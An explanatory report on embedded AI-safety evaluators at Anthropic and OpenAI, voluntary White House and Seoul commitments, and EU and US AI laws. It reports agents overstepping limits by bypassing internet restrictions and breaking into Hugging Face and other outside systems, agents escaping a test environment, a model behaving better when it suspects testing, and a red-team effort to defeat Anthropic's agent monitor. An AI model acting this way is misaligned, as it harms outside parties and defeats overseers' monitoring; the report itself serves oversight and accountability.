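Later that month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gave three reasons why tests of this kind are too narrow:

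- Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. A model with aims of its own might start running without permission inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor.
- The danger depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model. An outsider who has only the model can't tell whether the company monitors every use of it, or what staff do when something looks wrong.
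- A model may recognise a test and behave better than usual.

Apollo ran into the last problem with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The model misbehaved much less often than earlier ones, but it mentioned much more often that it might be in a test, and once wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". This made Apollo less confident that the model's behaviour had really improved.

Apollo had an interest in making this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the incidents of summer 2026 support the argument. OpenAI's models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic also disclosed that agents had escaped from a test environment and entered outside systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces such incidents to weaknesses in the companies'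 own monitoring and containment, which no independent evaluator had properly examined. According to Apollo, testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because the problem arose much earlier in development.

After the attack, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. They couldn't question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An evaluator who already knew the company's systems and had agreed access in advance could have started faster and probably seen more.

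### METR's pilot with four companies

METR had tried a broader kind of assessment earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The pilot worked like this:

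1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
2. METR tested the models and wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
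4. METR wrote one public report about all four.
5. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft. It made small edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very resistant to security measures. It expected the risk to grow substantially within months. The report came out in May, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

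The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas some of METR's earlier agreements had required METR to submit its work for approval. But METR admits that the pilot was not designed to hold companies robustly to account. Any company could leave without explanation until it had approved the use of its information, and METR would not have revealed that it had left. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left because it disliked what METR found.

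The companies could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. It was slow to contest redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but avoiding comparisons is a greater loss for readers, because a company has less reason to improve if nobody can see that it lags behind its rivals.

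A smaller exercise took place at Anthropic in March, at the suggestion of an Anthropic employee. One METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier company's internal systems.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

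On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Its six members use Anthropic's equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the team's reports but has no veto over their conclusions.

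Anthropic's other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, see less than METR does and have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic was also in early talks with several organisations, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside them. Instead of giving one team broad access, OpenAI gave each assessor a separate task:

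| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to escape their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Results go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second project, on monitoring, is agreed only in outline |
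| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a broader assessment should follow in early 2027 |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, which can also teach it to cheat. METR's part of the programme lets it examine versions of a model from partway through training, which is close to what Apollo had asked for.

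The six questions bring out the main differences between the two companies' arrangements.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the outsiders? | Anthropic chooses the organisations | OpenAI chooses the organisations and must approve each person Transluce sends |
| Who pays them? | METR takes no payment but accepts free use of Anthropic's models; Anthropic pays Accenture | METR and Transluce take no payment; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, equipment and workspace |
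| What may they see? | METR sees roughly what employees see; the others see less | What each task requires; Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
| What may they publish? | METR can publish its results after narrow redactions; the others have more limited rights | Their findings, after OpenAI has had a chance to request redactions; Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
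| What may they decide? | Nothing about Anthropic's models | Nothing about OpenAI's models, but Transluce can take concerns to the committee that can halt a release |
| Who can end the arrangement? | Anthropic, although it has promised ongoing access | Apollo's and Transluce's pilots end by themselves, and OpenAI must agree to any renewal |

### OpenAI's rules on disputes, conflicts and publication

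OpenAI's procedure for disputes is better than anything Anthropic has announced. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce staff first take a disagreement about access or redactions to their contact at OpenAI. They can then take it to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or approach the committee directly. The committee will receive Transluce's unredacted report.

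This could make the committee's veto over releases more useful, because Transluce, which can't stop a release itself, might tell the committee about problems that managers have kept from the board.

OpenAI's programme addresses conflicts of interest with disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually restrict where someone can work next. OpenAI can also screen Transluce's staff for conflicts, security and confidentiality before they start. It has good reason to check people who will see its secrets, but it could also use this power to reject a known critic. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI refuses. If it also reported which staff OpenAI rejected, outsiders could judge whether OpenAI was abusing this power.

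The rules on publication are more restrictive. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential to the arrangement.

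Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and casual mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over what readers learn from its staff, even when an employee is the only person willing to describe a problem that no document records.

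OpenAI had already asked for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is standard for security flaws, because attackers could use a published weakness before the company repairs it. It makes less sense when evaluators find that the company broke a promise, since publishing that finding early wouldn't help attackers.

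The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may prove the most serious limit, because the case for embedding evaluators rested largely on the dangers of models the public has not yet seen. Transluce can test at least one internal-only model, but its public report can cover only released models. The committee will get the results on internal-only models, but lawmakers and rival companies won't.

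### Altman's promise of employee-like access

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

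Even Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that interviews help evaluators because employees "tell you what you're missing". The rule also makes it harder for an employee to raise a concern discreetly, since OpenAI would find out before any substantive conversation took place.

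OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, wrote that the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

OpenAI had models to follow, although there is no settled standard. Anthropic had announced broader access for METR a month earlier. In September, Charnock and colleagues had recommended that evaluators see what the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers see, and that a company give reasons whenever it refuses a request. They also wanted continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI may have preferred to start small because a mistake could expose its most valuable secrets. That would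 be a reasonable explanation for a pilot, but Altman promised something different.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. But OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise, so Mowshowitz suspects a retreat from it. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a sign of independence, but Goodfire is still less clearly an outside check than the other three, because OpenAI wanted to buy it and its findings go mainly to OpenAI's staff.

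The episode is a useful test of Amodei's race to the top. OpenAI matched Anthropic's announcement the same day and had signed agreements two months later, so competition probably made it move faster. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed general support for embedded evaluation. But OpenAI didn't give evaluators access as broad as Anthropic's, the term that would have constrained it most. It did add a route for evaluators to reach its safety committee, which Anthropic could copy by giving evaluators a similar route to its trustees.

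### How much is AI speeding up Anthropic?

On 5 November METR published the most important result so far from an evaluation of this kind. It had tried to measure how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup was due to AI. If AI helps a company build better AI, which then helps even more, progress could become too fast for anyone to manage. This risk was Amodei's first reason for wanting to slow down.

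METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the question from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse data.

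The main public evidence comes from an index that combines many tests of AI models into a single score. Anthropic uses its own version of an index developed by the research group Epoch AI. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

| Comparison | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
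| Range under other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

A rate of 1.9 means Anthropic made almost two years' worth of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year. METR got a lower figure when it included other developers' models, and it offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

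METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate covers only tasks with clear criteria for success, so it may not apply well to skills such as choosing a good research question.

Faster progress could come from AI, but also from hiring more researchers or buying more chips. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic now makes two years' progress in one, that would mean AI supplies about 0.8 of the extra year. METR called its guess very uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

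Inside access affected the result, as adding newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz also writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If so, METR was not simply confirming what it already believed.

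### Most of the best evidence stayed secret

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk. But METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR began the work two months before Anthropic announced its new terms for embedded evaluators. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, a much broader right than the one it described in October. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a fair reason, because details of how Anthropic uses AI in research would help its rivals go faster, which would defeat the purpose of an assessment meant to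 support slowing down.

Still, readers have to trust METR on the most important part of its case. The redacted material included an analysis of the bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz. Experts who disagree about how soon AI could take over AI research would want to see it. METR found that much of the secret evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other specialists might have read it differently. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat the test, either. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, had said in October that evaluators need repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reports.

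Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts that they were necessary to get the report at all. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then see the evidence without Anthropic revealing it to competitors, as long as the lawmakers kept it secret.

### What Anthropic had told the public

METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version. The public version described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than 2x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version, where its central estimate was just under 2x. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it, but could plausibly exceed 2x. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading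 indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97x.

The public sentence was more reassuring than the evidence supported, though it wasn't false. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This is the clearest example at an AI company of an embedded evaluator narrowing the gap between what the company knows and what it tells people.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a threshold for AI's effect on research as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra later wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

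METR could publish this disagreement but couldn't settle it, because Anthropic wrote the policy and decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. According to NPR, the assessment did raise concern about how close companies are to letting AI build its own successors, and some people in the field called for new regulation.

### Can METR check Anthropic?

In September, a few days after Amodei's essay, Gyges (2026) gave a four-part argument in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check.

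The first criticism is that METR isn't independent enough. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

Gyges also objects to METR's funding. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* confirms that the organisation refuses cash from AI companies, but it does accept free use of their models, which can be worth a great deal. Its other funding is also linked to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic, according to Gyges. Its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation METR split off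 from and a RAND Corporation programme that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the RAND money was always meant for METR but admits to having no proof.

METR is also much smaller than the company it examines. It has told reporters that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Finally, Anthropic can take back any authority METR has, and METR's staff know that Anthropic can send them away if they cause trouble.

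METR has not answered Gyges point by point, but its record counters some of the criticism. In an August 2026 funding update, METR reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. With that much money, it doesn't depend on any AI company to meet its next payroll, although it still depends on them for access. METR has also rejected the label of auditor in the past, so some of the criticism applies more to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors than to anything METR promised.

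METR's published work is even better evidence. Two months after Gyges wrote, METR reported that Anthropic might have crossed one of its own warning thresholds, and it also disclosed how much Anthropic had redacted. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please the company would have left both out. But METR's account of its spring pilot supports Gyges, because METR admits there that the need for good relationships affected what it published. All of this is consistent with METR reporting its central findings honestly but giving companies the benefit of the doubt on smaller ones.

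The objection that evaluation teams are too small is partly right. Two or three people were enough to answer one well-defined question at Anthropic, but METR and Redwood struggled with the volume of material at OpenAI. A team of six can't watch a company of thousands, but it can look closely at a few things of its own choosing, and staff elsewhere may be more careful if they don't know where it will look next. Charnock and colleagues recommend using several evaluation organisations where one lacks the necessary expertise, which would also make it harder for a company to punish any one of them.

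The objection about authority still stands, because METR can inform the public about Anthropic but can't restrain it, and would lose its access if Anthropic withdrew its consent. Gyges thinks such an arrangement is worse than nothing if people mistake it for regulation. That argument is less convincing because METR's November report alarmed people rather than reassuring them, and strengthened calls for a law.

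Another, older worry is that outsiders will leak secrets. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The incidents show that attackers are interested in evaluators, which is one reason for requiring evaluators to work on the company's premises and use its equipment.

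### Employees who talk to evaluators

Embedded evaluators depend on employees being frank with them. OpenAI dismissed three researchers accused of sharing information with METR, a decision that is disputed. A company is entitled to act if its staff pass on trade secrets without permission. But if the three were only telling an evaluator about risks, their colleagues would learn from the dismissals to say as little as possible.

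In either case, employees need to know in advance what is allowed. Charnock and colleagues say that a company and its evaluators should agree on legal protections, among other terms, before work begins. A clear rule that staff may tell an embedded evaluator anything relevant to safety would protect them and pose little risk to the company, since the evaluator has already promised confidentiality. OpenAI's list of approved employees offers some clarity, but only by limiting who can speak freely.

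### What the companies changed

The best-documented response to an evaluator's criticism concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed this argument in May and did not think the report adequately supported it.

The report relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and imprecise questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic's argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could do all of the work. METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

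METR published its original review together with an updated one, which covered the changes METR expected Anthropic to make to its public report. METR promised a further review if the final text differed in any important way. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case still relied heavily on evidence that outsiders couldn't see.

This kind of revision makes Anthropic's reasoning more accurate but doesn't change how it trains or releases a model. METR had also recommended that Anthropic report indicators that would give earlier warning of faster progress. The private August report contained at least one such indicator, but the public learned what it implied only when METR revealed it.

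According to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI worked with METR on a stress test of its monitoring before announcing the November agreements, and has provisionally agreed to another test.

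## Voluntary accords with governments and the step to law

METR can study Anthropic from the inside only while Anthropic agrees to it. A government could require Anthropic to allow it, but the US government has mostly asked companies for promises instead. Companies made promises to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and to the White House again in September 2026, mentioning outside testing each time. Laws in the European Union, California and New York now penalise companies for failing to do some of what they promised.

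### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) first lists "internal and external red teaming", which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The tests were to cover dangers including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and models that act outside human control.

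The commitments gave no details of who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*. A company could therefore hire a friendly consultant for a week of outside testing and say that it had met its commitment.

The original promises also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so the companies could keep selling their existing models without new tests. When the second group joined, the White House changed the promises to cover models more powerful than the company's own best model.

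Another commitment was to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who steals them has the model. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* reports that senior US officials had warned that China or other adversaries might try to steal leading companies' models, and that the government had already briefed the companies on the threat. The companies also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-made images and audio, and publish what their models could and couldn't do.

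The White House had no clear way to enforce the companies' commitments. Its chief of staff, Jeff Zients, promised to use every lever the government had but added that "we do need legislation", according to Michigan Public (2023). The commitments were meant to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The next president revoked Biden's later executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

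### Did the companies keep them?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of whether companies kept these commitments. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 specific items, such as whether a company used outside red teams, and looked for evidence of each in what the 16 companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company got one point for an item if the evidence was sufficient and none otherwise. Two researchers separately assigned all 480 scores and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

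The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. This doesn't show that joining the Forum made them behave better, because they are also the largest developers and have more staff to test models and write reports.

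Scores on single items varied much more than the averages suggest:

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Take part in a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Run red-team tests on every listed kind of risk | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams resources or authority | 2 |
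| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best on what they had commercial reasons to do anyway, such as reporting their models' abilities, which also advertises them. OpenAI and Anthropic earned their points for sharing information with the government by signing agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models directly.

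Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with 11 scoring zero. The study gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the individual companies' scores average 17%. The next lowest average, 34%, was for the promise to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. That result is harder to excuse, because a reward can attract reports only if people know about it.

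### What the scores leave out

Wang and colleagues note that a company may have kept a promise without publishing proof. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. Describing how a company guards its weights could help a thief, and a company may not be free to release information it has shared with a government or a rival. The researchers also ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence used to judge it. The low score for security is therefore weak evidence that security was poor, though it does show that the public had no way to check.

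Other features of the method made the scores too high. The average score for labelling AI-made content was 92%, but several companies got full marks because they made no images or audio to label. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the child-protection point by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

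The study could not show whether the promises changed companies' behaviour. Companies might have tested their models and published the results without making the promises, and nobody had measured what they were doing beforehand. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, apply only to companies for which they make sense, and require a public progress report, for example after six months.

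### Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, met the first of these tests better. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, describing the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Four more companies signed later.

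The Seoul text was looser on outside testing. Companies would consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They would also explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments and academics took part, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

The promise to publish a framework was easy to check because it had a date and a visible result. In 2025, METR counted 12 companies that had published one, some of them after the deadline. That is a better record than companies had on most of the White House commitments, and it probably prepared the way for California's law, which made the frameworks a legal duty. Publishing a framework is easier than keeping the promise to hold back a dangerous model, which depends on thresholds that the company writes and interprets, as METR's dispute with Anthropic over an early-warning threshold showed.

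Outside testing also caused a dispute. In August 2025 Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published the first account of the model's safety testing weeks later. Google maintained that it was honouring its promises, and a breach is hard to prove because the commitments use wording such as "as appropriate".

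### The accord of September 2026

The next agreement followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. President Trump had already signed an executive order on AI oversight on 2 June. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because of concerns about a similar policy. The order led to a voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier systems, but the administration kept it confidential. On 9 September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) asked Trump to publish it. While the framework remains secret, outsiders can't tell what the government tests or what happens if a model does badly.

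On 29 September Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the 2023 commitments, did not. The accord fits on one page, with a second for the signatures, and asks each company for four layers of control:

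1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use. These should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside assessor.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside assessor.

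The third layer matters most for outside oversight. Each company should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The auditor or evaluator checks whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".

That is a narrower question than whether the controls are good enough. If a company decides to monitor only a tenth of its AI agents' work, an assessor could give it a clean report for monitoring that tenth reliably, even though nobody watches the rest. Anthropic's October terms let METR look for problems that the company has not thought of, but a short annual visit from a consulting firm would also satisfy the accord. The company chooses the assessor, and the assessor reports to the company's board.

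The fourth layer could still be useful. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team like the one in the second layer is little help if executives can ignore it. A direct route to independent directors gives the team another chance to have its warnings heard, if the directors are willing to listen.

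*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord sets no deadline or penalty and puts nobody in charge of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

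On the same day, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. This fits the theory that companies make promises to head off laws, but it is weak evidence, because the president had opposed regulation long before the companies signed anything.

### Is a moral commitment enough?

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the accord as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Mark Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to trust that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that safety doesn't conflict with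 innovation because it is how a company earns trust.

Huang's argument works best where customers can see the danger and suffer from it themselves. For example, a bank won't buy an AI agent that deletes its records. The argument works less well when the harm falls on people other than the customers, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, or when a company can keep an incident quiet.

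A better defence of voluntary agreements is that they are quick and easy to change. Nobody yet knows the best way to assess a frontier company from the inside, and a law that fixed one method in 2026 might require the wrong tests in 2028. Under a voluntary agreement, companies can try different approaches and concentrate on reducing risk without worrying that every document they write will become evidence in court. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) describes the accord as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

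Days before the signing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the SEC. The critic James Görgen (2026) argues in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the companies that had lost control of their agents thus won the president's approval to police themselves. He also objects to the terms, pointing out that no public authority will receive the auditors' reports or be able to impose sanctions.

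The record of the 2023 commitments mostly supports the critics. Companies kept the promises that were cheap to keep or good for sales, and left little evidence of whether they kept the rest. The accord improves on the 2023 text, which asked mainly for tests of models, by asking for continuing checks on a company's controls. But it still gives the public no way of knowing who has complied, which Wang and colleagues considered the most serious flaw in the earlier commitments. The accord may have encouraged OpenAI to admit outside assessors in November, although Altman had promised to do so before the signing. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

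### What the law now requires

The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act (2024) requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act leaves open whether outsiders must do the evaluating, but in July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that covers this question and gives companies one way to show that they comply.

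Under the code, a company must have qualified independent evaluators test such a model in addition to its own tests. It may skip outside testing only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early and properly but could not find a suitable evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code also requires companies to give some independent researchers free access after release, and forbids them to retaliate against researchers who follow the rules and publish unwelcome findings. The White House accord states no such protection.

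Companies that refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, must convince the Commission in some other way that they obey the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This is the only arrangement described here in which a public authority can choose the assessor against the company's wishes. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can order the company to reduce that risk, restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

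California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies on disclosure. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use of its models. These summaries cover the stage of development that the evaluators inside OpenAI may not discuss publicly. But the company writes them itself, and no outsider has to check them.

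New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach. From January 2027, large developers must publish their safety protocols and tell the state about serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers and report every year. The office could develop its own expertise and so depend less on what companies choose to disclose.

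| | Must an outsider assess the model? | Who chooses the outsider? | What follows a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Usually, for companies that follow the code | The company, or the Commission for its own evaluations | The company must take it into account; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model and impose fines |
| California's SB 53 | No | The company, if it uses one | Nothing automatic; the state can seek up to $1 million per violation if the company breaks its own framework |
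| New York's RAISE Act | No | The company, if it uses one | Nothing automatic; the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for later ones |
| White House accord | Yes, but only as a promise | The company | The board's committee should make sure the company fixes the problem |

The American fines are small. California counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and it is negligible for a company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic. The publicity of a lawsuit would probably hurt more, and an investigation could make public documents that no evaluator has been allowed to publish.

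Under another model, the state would license private assessors. As introduced in 2025, California's Senate Bill 813 would have let the attorney general approve independent bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. The bill did not pass that year. Licensing would help keep assessors competent, since the state could refuse unqualified ones and remove careless ones. But developers could still choose among the licensed bodies, which would give each body a reason to be a little more lenient than its competitors. Because of the legal defence, a carelessly issued certificate could also leave an injured person without compensation.

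### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants Congress to go further. On 30 November 2026 he published an early outline of a federal law with five elements:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks of the models they release commercially.
2. The law would require testing and auditing.
3. Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors ever faster and with little human involvement.
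5. A further set of rules would pace the frontier, meaning that they would control how quickly the most capable models improve.

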